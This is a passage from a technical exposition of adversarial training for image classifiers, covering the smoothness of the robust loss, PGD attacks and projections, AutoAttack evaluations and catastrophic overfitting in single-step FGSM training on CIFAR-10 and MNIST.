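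A descent step using the gradient at a worst perturbation can raise the robust loss. Cevher (2023) teaches an example in *Mathematics of Data*, where the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and gradient descent moves θ to the left, where |θ| is larger. Danskin's theorem guarantees that moving along the gradient at a worst perturbation raises the robust loss. But directional derivatives at a kink are one-sided, so moving the opposite way need not lower it.

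No direction could have reduced |θ| at θ = 0, because that is already its minimum. In the linear example from the previous section, ties also occur at points where some directions reduce the robust loss. Let x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and θ = (1, 0), now with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.7. Since the second weight is zero, changing the second input value doesn't affect the loss, so the corners δ = (−0.7, 0.7) and δ = (−0.7, −0.7) tie for the maximum. The robust loss is 0.554.

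| Update from θ = (1, 0), step size 0.5 | New θ | New robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the corner (−0.7, 0.7) | (1.064, 0.255) | 0.568 |
| Gradient at the corner (−0.7, −0.7) | (1.064, −0.043) | 0.568 |
| Shortest weighted average of the two gradients | (1.064, 0) | 0.546 |

A gradient step computed at either corner moves the second weight off zero. The adversary then switches to the other corner, where the loss is higher than before the step. The update in the last row keeps the second weight at zero and lowers the loss.

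Latorre and colleagues base their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on that update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the procedure. DDi collects M perturbations for each example, computes the parameter gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$, finds nonnegative weights summing to 1 that make the combined gradient g* as short as possible, and steps along −g*. A standard property of the shortest vector in a convex set is that $g_i\cdot g^*\ge\|g^*\|^2$ for every i. A short step along −g* therefore lowers the loss at all M perturbations, unless g* = 0, in which case no direction does.

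On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training. For networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch), robustness rose faster early on with DDi, and training was more stable. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are much closer to what people use. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher tells students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

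Near-ties between perturbations can do similar damage, and they may be common. In a seminar on *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher showed that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at perturbations that are far apart, with losses that cluster around a value far above the clean loss. Suppose that the loss at the best perturbation exceeds the loss at another by h, and that their gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict, so $g_1\cdot g_2<0$. A step $-\alpha g_1$ raises the loss at the second perturbation by about $\alpha|g_1\cdot g_2|$. Once α is larger than about $h/|g_1\cdot g_2|$, the robust loss ends up higher than it started, even though $g_1$ was its correct gradient at the starting point. Near-ties do no harm unless the gradients conflict, and Cevher's plots don't show how often that happens.

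### How far the gradient can jump

Liu and colleagues bound the damage using the three constants $L_\theta$, $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ of the clean loss. Their Proposition 2 has a short proof. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂. Then

$$f_\epsilon(\theta_1)-f_\epsilon(\theta_2)=f(\theta_1;x+\delta_1)-f(\theta_2;x+\delta_2)\le f(\theta_1;x+\delta_1)-f(\theta_2;x+\delta_1)\le L_\theta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

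The first inequality holds because δ₂ is the worst perturbation at θ₂, so replacing it with δ₁ cannot increase the subtracted term. Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the same bound on the reverse difference. The robust loss therefore has Lipschitz constant at most $L_\theta$ for any norm and radius.

For the gradients, we add and subtract $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2;x+\delta_1)$ and use the triangle inequality:

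$$\|\nabla f_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla f_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|_p\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

(At a kink, ∇f_ε can be the gradient at any of the worst perturbations.) The last step holds because two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. Both bounds also hold for the average over a training set.

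The term $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, so it leaves room for a jump. Here $L_{\theta x}$ measures input changes in the same $\ell_p$ norm as the perturbation set. If we measure them in the Euclidean norm instead, we need the Euclidean width of the ball, and the term becomes

$$2\epsilon\,d^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/p)}L_{\theta x}.$$

For CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, this width is about 3.48, while 2ε is only 0.063. Kanai and colleagues restate the proposition with a Euclidean constant but keep the factor 2ε, which is correct for p up to 2 but too small by a factor of √d for $\ell_\infty$. The √d is a worst case, and the jump is only 2ε when a single weight of a linear model changes sign.

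A function is approximately smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved plus a fixed amount η. For the robust loss, β is $L_{\theta\theta}$ and η is $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$. The descent lemma then gains an extra term $\eta\|\theta'-\theta\|$, and a gradient step of size α is certain to lower the loss only if

$$\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f_\epsilon(\theta)\|>\eta.$$

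Far from a minimum, where gradients are long, gradient descent behaves much as it does in ordinary training. Once the gradient is shorter than η, no step size comes with a guarantee. (Convergence rates and bounds on generalisation both use this weaker property.)

The same analysis covers ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues allow the clean gradient to jump by up to $D_{\theta\theta}$ when θ changes and up to $D_{\theta x}$ when the input changes, so the fixed amount becomes $\eta=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}+D_{\theta\theta}+D_{\theta x}$. Ordinary training of such a network already has the $D_{\theta\theta}$ term, and adversarial training adds the other two terms.

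Kanai and colleagues correctly object that Proposition 2 is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the gradient jumps. If the worst input moves at most C times as far as θ does, the robust loss is smooth with constant $L_{\theta\theta}+CL_{\theta x}$, and the bound on the gradient's change has no fixed term. Liu and colleagues argue separately for kinks, assuming that the worst input changes abruptly and that different inputs give different parameter gradients. The disagreement is therefore about whether the worst input moves continuously with θ.

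### Strong concavity and the penalty of Sinha and colleagues

The worst input moves continuously if the inner problem has a single, well-defined peak. Suppose the loss is μ-strongly concave in δ, meaning that it stays concave after we add $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. For the rest of this section, $L_{\theta x}$ is defined using the Euclidean norm. We also need the matching constant $L_{x\theta}$, the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient $\nabla_xf$ with respect to θ.

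Since δ₁ maximises the loss at θ₁ over a convex set, moving from δ₁ towards δ₂ cannot raise that loss to first order. The same holds for δ₂ at θ₂. Adding these two conditions to the definition of strong concavity gives

$$\mu\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|^2\le\big(\nabla_xf(\theta_1;x+\delta_1)-\nabla_xf(\theta_2;x+\delta_1)\big)\cdot(\delta_1-\delta_2)\le L_{x\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|.$$

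So the worst perturbation moves at most $L_{x\theta}/\mu$ times as far as θ, and the robust loss has smoothness constant at most

$$L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\mu}.$$

If f has continuous second derivatives, the two cross constants are equal, because one is the largest norm of the matrix of mixed derivatives and the other is the largest norm of its transpose. The second term is then $L_{\theta x}^2/\mu$. The proof uses only the convexity of the perturbation set, so the result holds for every $\ell_p$ ball with p ≥ 1, including the $\ell_\infty$ cube, despite its corners.

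The trouble is that losses are rarely concave in the input. The logistic loss of a linear model is convex in x, which is why its worst perturbations lie on the boundary of the ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get around this by changing the problem. They drop the hard limit on δ and charge the adversary for distance. With a squared Euclidean cost, the inner problem becomes

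$$\max_\delta\; f(\theta;x+\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Let $L_{xx}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient with respect to the input. If γ is larger than $L_{xx}$, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, and the adversary's problem is strongly concave with μ = γ − $L_{xx}$. The problem is then easy to solve, and the resulting training loss is smooth.

The price is a limit on the size of the perturbations. At the maximum, the input gradient balances the penalty, so $\nabla_xf(\theta;x+\delta)=\gamma\delta$. Since γ exceeds $L_{xx}$,

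$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_xf(\theta;x+\delta)\|_2}{\gamma}<\frac{\|\nabla_xf(\theta;x+\delta)\|_2}{L_{xx}}.$$

For example, if the input gradient has length 1 and $L_{xx}$ is 10, the method covers perturbations shorter than 0.1. Sinha and colleagues describe this as moderate robustness, in particular against imperceptible perturbations. Whether the method reaches the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 depends on the curvature of the network's loss.

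With a fixed γ, the radius also varies between examples. The adversary moves an input further if its gradient is larger, so the budget applies to the training set as a whole. The robust loss over a fixed $\ell_2$ ball of radius ε is still guaranteed to be at most the penalised maximum plus γε²/2. This bound holds for any ε, but it grows with ε², and with γ above $L_{xx}$ it soon becomes too loose to be useful. The method also needs a finite $L_{xx}$, which rules out ReLU networks.

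### Inside the ball, on the sphere and at a corner

Kanai and colleagues keep the hard ball and study the loss near a single local maximum. Their Lemma 4 covers a maximum strictly inside the ball, where the input gradient is zero. If every eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives in the input is at most −c there, the maximum moves smoothly as θ changes, at a rate of at most $L_{\theta x}/c$. As long as the attack follows this maximum, the robust loss has local smoothness constant at most $L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}^2/c$. This matches the strongly concave result, with c in place of μ, and it holds for every norm because the maximum lies strictly inside the ball.

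For example, they plot the loss of a model that passes the score u = θ·x through a swish unit, u·sigmoid(u), with x = (−1, 1), y = 1 and $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.6. The loss is highest where the swish is lowest, at a score of about −1.28. At θ = (1.2, −1.2), the adversary can reach any score from −3.84 to −0.96. This range includes −1.28, so the loss reaches its maximum inside the square of allowed perturbations.

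Kanai and colleagues attribute the smoothness of the robust loss there to Lemma 4, but the lemma doesn't apply. The score depends on δ only through θ·δ, so a line of perturbations reaches the same maximum, and the loss has zero curvature along that line. The robust loss is smooth because changing the score has no first-order effect at the bottom of the swish, so the parameter gradient is zero at all the tied perturbations. By Danskin's theorem, ties between perturbations with equal gradients do not create a kink.

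Lemma 5 covers the case where the maximum lies on the boundary of an $\ell_2$ ball. Kanai and colleagues add the constraint to the inner problem with a Lagrange multiplier and require every singular value of the resulting matrix of second derivatives to be at least some c > 0. We can derive a more concrete condition.

At a maximum on the sphere, the input gradient $g=\nabla_xf(\theta;x+\delta)$ points straight outwards, so g = λδ with λ = ‖g‖/ε. Let θ move at unit speed, and write $\dot\delta$ for the velocity of the maximum. Since δ stays on the sphere, $\dot\delta$ is perpendicular to δ. If we differentiate g = λδ and take the inner product of both sides with $\dot\delta$, the term containing the change in λ vanishes. What remains is

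$$\lambda\|\dot\delta\|^2=\dot\delta\cdot H\dot\delta+\dot\delta\cdot b,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives in the input and b is the rate at which the input gradient changes because of θ alone. The length of b is at most $L_{\theta x}$. If κ is the largest curvature (eigenvalue) of H, or zero if that is negative, then

$$\|\dot\delta\|\le\frac{L_{\theta x}}{\lambda-\kappa}=\frac{\epsilon L_{\theta x}}{\|g\|-\epsilon\kappa}.$$

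The maximizer δ therefore moves smoothly whenever ‖g‖ > εκ, meaning the input gradient is longer than the radius times the largest input curvature. If κ bounds the curvature over the whole ball, the condition also makes $f-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ strongly concave, so δ is its only maximizer and there are no ties. The same ratio of gradient to curvature limits the perturbations that the method of Sinha and colleagues can cover. The multiplier λ on a hard $\ell_2$ ball plays the same role as their penalty γ, except that λ varies from example to example.

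For logistic regression, a linear model, the bound reproduces the rate ε/‖θ‖₂ from the previous section. The derivation uses only the curvature along the sphere, perpendicular to δ. Here δ is parallel to θ, and moving perpendicular to θ doesn't change the score, so this curvature is zero. The input gradient has length s‖θ‖₂, and as θ turns, the part of the gradient's change that alters its direction has a rate of at most s. The bound is therefore εs/(s‖θ‖₂) = ε/‖θ‖₂.

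Kanai and colleagues could not extend Lemma 5 to $\ell_\infty$ because their method differentiates the norm twice, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is not twice differentiable. But a corner of the cube is easy to handle directly. Suppose δ is a corner and every coordinate of the input gradient at x + δ is nonzero and points out of the cube. Any small move into the cube then lowers the loss, so the corner is a local maximum whatever the curvature. As θ changes, the local maximum stays at that corner until some coordinate of the input gradient changes sign. While the attack stays there, the robust loss has the clean constant $L_{\theta\theta}$.

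No coordinate of the input gradient can change by more than $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance that θ moves. The corner is therefore safe as long as θ moves less than

$$\frac{\min_i|g_i|}{L_{\theta x}}.$$

With 3,072 coordinates, the smallest is likely to be close to zero, so this distance may be tiny. The effect of the sign change depends on how the loss curves along the edge of the cube. If the loss curves downwards, the maximum moves gradually away from the corner and the gradient of the robust loss doesn't jump. If the loss is straight, as in a linear model, the maximum jumps to the other end of the edge. If the loss curves upwards, the maximum jumps to the other end even before the sign changes, while both ends are still local maxima.

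All these results follow one local maximum as the parameters change. Kanai and colleagues note that a network's loss can have many local maxima, and that the attack may land on a different one after each update, which can produce a kink even under $\ell_2$. The discontinuity in the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack comes from taking the sign of the gradient. Kanai and colleagues conjecture that $\ell_\infty$ training with PGD is not smooth because the projection back into the ball is discontinuous, but this projection only clips each coordinate, which is continuous.

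### Flattening the loss in the input

Some defences try to make the loss flatter around each input, so that small perturbations do less harm. Kanai and colleagues argue that this has a drawback. A flatter loss has smaller second derivatives in the input, which makes c in Lemmas 4 and 5 smaller and $L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}^2/c$ larger. They suggest that this could explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

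The argument treats an upper bound as if it were the actual constant, and it holds $L_{\theta x}$ fixed while c shrinks. A loss with one parameter and one input value lets us compute the true answer. Take

$$f(\theta;\delta)=a\theta\delta-\frac{b}{2}\delta^2,\qquad|\delta|\le\epsilon,$$

with a > 0 and b ≥ 0. Here $L_{\theta\theta}=0$, $L_{\theta x}=a$ and the curvature in the input is −b. For b > 0, the worst perturbation is aθ/b as long as that lies within the limits, and the robust loss is then a²θ²/(2b). For larger |θ| the perturbation sits at the limit, and the robust loss is aε|θ| − bε²/2, which is a straight line on each side. The slope thus goes from −aε to aε across a bend of width 2bε/a.

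| ε = 0.25 | Second derivative in the bend | Width of the bend | Total change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 1, b = 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | infinite (a kink) | 0 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Kanai and colleagues are right if we reduce only the input curvature b. The smoothness constant grows tenfold in the second row, and the bend becomes a kink in the third. But the total change in slope stays at $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$, the most that Proposition 2 allows, so the same change happens over a shorter distance. If we make the loss less sensitive to the input in every respect, as in the last row, the smoothness constant falls. Adding any fixed function of θ to the loss doesn't change this comparison.

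On an $\ell_2$ sphere, even lowering the curvature alone need not make the robust loss rougher. The bound derived above has ‖g‖ − εκ in the denominator, so for a given input gradient, a smaller κ makes the bound smaller. The raw score of a linear model has no input curvature, and its worst perturbation still varies smoothly with θ except at θ = 0. Shortening the input gradient does make the robust loss rougher if $L_{\theta x}$ doesn't fall to match. The effect of a particular flattening method therefore depends on which of these quantities it changes most, and that cannot be determined from the lemmas.

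### Weak convexity

One property of the robust loss survives every norm and every radius. A function is weakly convex if it becomes convex once we add a large enough multiple of the squared parameter norm. For any fixed δ, the clean loss has smoothness constant $L_{\theta\theta}$, so it can curve downwards by at most that much, and

$$f(\theta;x+\delta)+\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

is convex in θ. The maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. The added term doesn't depend on δ, so taking the maximum over δ gives $f_\epsilon(\theta)+\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which is convex too. The robust loss is therefore weakly convex with the same constant $L_{\theta\theta}$. Neither $L_{\theta x}$ nor ε appears, and it makes no difference how many worst perturbations tie.

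It follows that the robust loss can have kinks shaped like |θ| but none shaped like −|θ|. If g is the parameter gradient at any worst perturbation for θ, then for every θ',

$$f_\epsilon(\theta')\ge f_\epsilon(\theta)+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

The descent lemma bounded the loss from above, and kinks break that bound. This is the matching bound from below, which kinks leave intact.

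The lower bound also gives one reason why the failure of descent found by Latorre and colleagues may do little harm. Suppose the robust loss at θ' is lower than at θ by more than $\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$. The bound then implies that g·(θ' − θ) is negative, so a short enough step along −g brings the parameters closer to θ', even if it raises the loss. In the linear example with radius 0.7, the robust loss at θ' = (2, 0) is 0.437, and the update that raised the robust loss from 0.554 to 0.568 also cut the distance to θ' from 1 to 0.97. This argument does not explain why PGD training beats DDi on networks with ReLU units, because their clean losses can have downward-pointing kinks, and then no finite $L_{\theta\theta}$ exists.

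For smooth networks, the same inequality also covers attacks that miss the exact maximum. Suppose that an attack finds a perturbation whose loss is within τ of the true maximum, and let g be the parameter gradient there. The robust loss at θ' is at least the loss of that same perturbation at θ', so

$$f_\epsilon(\theta')\ge f_\epsilon(\theta)-\tau+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

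Unlike Danskin's formula for the gradient, this result doesn't require the worst perturbation to be unique or to be found exactly. A weak attack weakens the result only through τ, the amount by which the search falls short of the maximum.

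## Finding the worst perturbation with projected gradient steps

Nearly all adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to keep the shortfall τ small. The name comes from minimisation, but here the steps increase the loss. One round of training on an example (x, y), with radius ε, step size ρ and K steps, goes as follows.

1. Draw δ at random from the perturbation set, or set δ = 0.
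2. Compute the input gradient $g=\nabla_x f(\theta;x+\delta,y)$.
3. Add ρv(g) to δ, where v(g) is the direction of steepest ascent for the chosen norm.
4. Project: replace δ with the nearest point of the perturbation set.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are done.
6. Hold δ fixed, compute the parameter gradient at x + δ and update θ.

Each update therefore needs K + 1 gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255, which is enough to reach any corner of the cube from its centre but not to cross from one side to the other. For MNIST at radius 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

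### Which way is up

A small move v changes the loss by about g·v. By the dual-norm formula, the best v with $\|v\|_p\le1$ gains $\|g\|_q$, and its entries are

$$v_i=\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

This is again the gradient of the dual norm, evaluated at g instead of θ. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use it to build attacks for every p ≥ 2.

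| Norm | Steepest ascent direction | For g = (3, −1, 0.5) | Gain per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | sign of each entry | (1, −1, 1) | 4.5 |
| $\ell_4$ | the formula with q = 4/3 | (0.93, −0.65, 0.51) | 3.70 |
| $\ell_2$ | $g/\|g\|_2$ | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | 3.20 |
| $\ell_1$ | largest entry only | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

The $\ell_1$ direction is correct but slow, because it changes one colour value per step, and a perturbation of $\ell_1$ length 12 inside the pixel range has to change at least 12 values. SLIDE, an earlier $\ell_1$ attack by Tramèr and Boneh, moves a fixed number of the values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. Croce and Hein showed that the pixel range partly justifies this shortcut, because the best step within that range pushes values to the end of their range, largest gradient first, until the budget runs out. Their attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, adapts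 the number of values it moves. It starts with a fifth of all values (614 on CIFAR-10) and then regularly resets the number to two thirds of the number of values changed by the best perturbation so far.

### Getting back into the ball

For $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. For $\ell_2$, it multiplies a δ that is too long by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. For $\ell_1$, it shrinks the absolute value of every entry by the same amount λ and sets an entry to zero if its absolute value is smaller than λ. Sorting the entries by absolute value finds the λ that makes the remaining absolute values add up to ε, in about d log d operations. For example, projecting (2, 1.5, 0.2) onto the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 2 takes λ = 0.75 and gives (1.25, 0.75, 0).

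Under $\ell_\infty$, the ball and the pixel range both constrain each value separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection. Under $\ell_1$, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range can miss the nearest allowed point. Suppose an image has just two values, x = (0.8, 0.5), the radius is 0.6 and a gradient step has led to δ = (1.0, 0.4). Projecting onto the ball gives (0.6, 0), and clipping then gives (0.2, 0), whose $\ell_1$ norm is only a third of the radius. The nearest allowed point is (0.2, 0.4), whose norm equals the radius.

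Earlier $\ell_1$ attacks projected the perturbation onto the $\ell_1$ ball and then clipped the perturbed input to its valid range. Croce and Hein proved that the result never has a larger $\ell_1$ norm than the exact projection, and has a strictly smaller one under mild conditions, so these attacks cannot reach part of the perturbation set. Their exact method limits each coordinate's change to what the input range allows during the projection, and it is about as fast. The worst perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the set, which are hard to reach, so their attack spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε.

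The new method greatly lowered the measured robustness of some models. At $\ell_1$ radius 12 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a network published by Xu and Yang in 2020 fell from the reported 59.63% to 7.6% under an $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack built around the method. The accuracy of two networks by Maini and colleagues fell much less, from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%.

### The sign jumps, the projection does not

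Clipping is continuous, so it cannot cause the non-smoothness that Kanai and colleagues blame on it. More generally, projection onto any closed convex set never increases distances. Write Πu for the point of the set nearest to u. The line from Πu to u makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from Πu to any other point of the set, since otherwise a small move towards that point would get closer to u. Applying this to Πu and Πv, and adding the two inequalities, gives

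$$\|\Pi u-\Pi v\|_2^2\le(u-v)\cdot(\Pi u-\Pi v)\le\|u-v\|_2\,\|\Pi u-\Pi v\|_2,$$

and so $\|\Pi u-\Pi v\|_2\le\|u-v\|_2$. The argument covers every $\ell_p$ ball with p ≥ 1, with or without the pixel range.

The jump comes from line 3 of the algorithm. When an entry of g passes through zero, its sign switches from −1 to 1 and the step in that coordinate changes by 2ρ, however small the change in θ that caused it. With ρ = 2/255, the step changes by 4/255, a quarter of the cube's width. Projection can shrink the difference, which disappears if later steps push both perturbations onto the same face of the cube.

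For other norms, the direction v(g) jumps at the kinks of the dual norm, with g in place of θ. When p is between 2 and infinity, v(g) therefore doesn't jump as a single entry of g passes through zero, but its slope there is infinite. Mehouachi and Jabari try to fix this by adding a small constant to every $|g_i|$ before taking the power. That bounds the slope on either side of zero but brings the jump back, because the entry of v(g) still changes sign at zero but no longer shrinks to zero there. The jump need not be small. With p = 32, a constant of $10^{-12}$ (the value they use on ImageNet) and $\|g\|_q=1$, the entry jumps from about −0.41ε to 0.41ε.

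### How near PGD comes to the maximum

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD could solve the inner problem, which in 2017 was usually considered hopeless for a neural network because the loss is far from concave in the input. They restarted PGD many times on the same image. In 20 runs from random points of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. For a handful of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used up to 100,000 starts, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points of the ball. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

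Their own results already showed some room for improvement.

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, few steps | 93.2% (40) | 50.0% (7) |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100) | 45.8% (20) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Restarts helped on MNIST even though most runs ended at similar losses, because an image counts as broken if any of the 20 runs succeeds. A small difference in loss is enough to push an image over the decision boundary.

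Later attacks confirmed that PGD alone is not a safe test. When Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, they found classifiers on which some of its attacks fail dramatically while another works well. They also found that attacks with similar success rates on the same model can succeed on different images, so AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image. In an extreme case from their $\ell_1$ experiments, a network whose gradients give little useful information had a clean accuracy of 79.4%. At radius 12, 100 steps of $\ell_1$-APGD reduced its accuracy to 41.4%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%. This doesn't refute the conjecture as stated, since Square Attack uses no gradients and Mądry and colleagues had studied ordinary and PGD-trained networks, but it does show that tightly clustered losses don't guarantee that the true maximum is close by.

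Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a direct measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem. It is the most that the linear approximation at the current δ could still gain by moving anywhere in the ball:

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_p\le\epsilon} g\cdot(\delta'-\delta)=\epsilon\|g\|_q-g\cdot\delta.$$

For $\ell_\infty$, the first-order stationary condition is a sum of nonnegative terms $\epsilon|g_i|-g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The sum is zero exactly when, for every coordinate, either $g_i$ is zero or $\delta_i$ has reached the limit $\pm\epsilon$ with the same sign as $g_i$.

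The relationship between c and τ depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is concave in the input, τ is at most c. If it is convex, τ is at least c, so a small c is necessary but not sufficient for a good attack. The convex case may be more relevant, since Mehouachi and Jabari report that the loss becomes locally convex around training images within a few epochs. The value of c also scales with the gradient. An extremely confident network has almost no gradient, so c is tiny even if a perturbation that fools the network exists elsewhere in the ball.

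The measure is still informative in practice. Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten steps at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by c. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as c approached zero. Across training runs with different step sizes, the distribution of c also tracked final robustness, while the distribution of the loss barely differed. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later used a high c after PGD as a sign of a rugged loss surface, where successive steps point in different directions.

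Wang and colleagues found that accurate attacks are unnecessary early in training and may do harm. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved final robustness. Their method therefore starts with a high threshold on c, lowers it steadily to zero, and stops attacking each image once its c falls below the current threshold.

### The attack maximises the loss, not the errors

Even a perfect solution of the inner problem can miss a perturbation that causes misclassification. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, because the error rate has no useful gradient. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, drawing on joint work with Cevher and others, argues that this substitution is sound only for the outer problem. Cross-entropy (suitably scaled) is an upper bound on the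 error, so minimizing it pushes the error down, but an adversary who maximizes it need not cause any error.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. One perturbation leads to probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and another to (0.48, 0.51, 0.01). The inner problem selects the first because its loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.73, but the network classifies that input correctly and misclassifies the second. With two classes, a misclassified input always has a higher loss than a correctly classified one with the same label. With K classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one, but either outcome is possible in between. For CIFAR-10, that range is 0.69 to 2.30.

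Alternatively, the two problems can have different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most increases the score of j minus the score of the correct class. The attacker then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference over all j, and the network misclassifies the perturbed image exactly when that difference is positive. The outer problem still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker chose. Cevher and co-authors call the attack BETA, for best targeted attack. It requires nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong class.

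The change corrects the attacker's objective but makes the outer problem less regular. The ordinary robust loss is continuous but not differentiable everywhere. In the new scheme, two perturbations can have the same score difference but different cross-entropies. For example, probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) both have a difference of zero, but their losses are 0.69 and 1.10. The training loss jumps when the attacker switches from one to the other, and Danskin's theorem no longer applies.

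In practice, the objection matters more for some networks than for others. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 network with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on score differences. The network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps of this attack, slightly more than the 45.8% it kept after 20 steps on cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy evidently did little damage there, although the score-difference attack didn't search class by class. To cover both cases, AutoAttack includes one PGD variant for each kind of loss.

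### Training with a single step

PGD is slow, so researchers have long looked for faster alternatives. FGSM takes only one step, of length ε, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii a network trained on FGSM examples learns to handle those examples and has no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived FGSM with a small change in *Fast is better than free*. They draw δ uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ cube, take one sign step of length ρ, clip the result to the cube and update θ. An epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

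The CIFAR-10 results at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 show how delicate the method is. The robust accuracies are measured against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from δ = 0 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
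| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues say the third row is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training is still more than four points ahead when it uses the same modern schedule.

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training. A ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss found by PGD had never been more than 5% higher than the average found by FGSM. They also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between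 the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point in the cube around it. Within one epoch it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the cube.

The reason is curvature. For a perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

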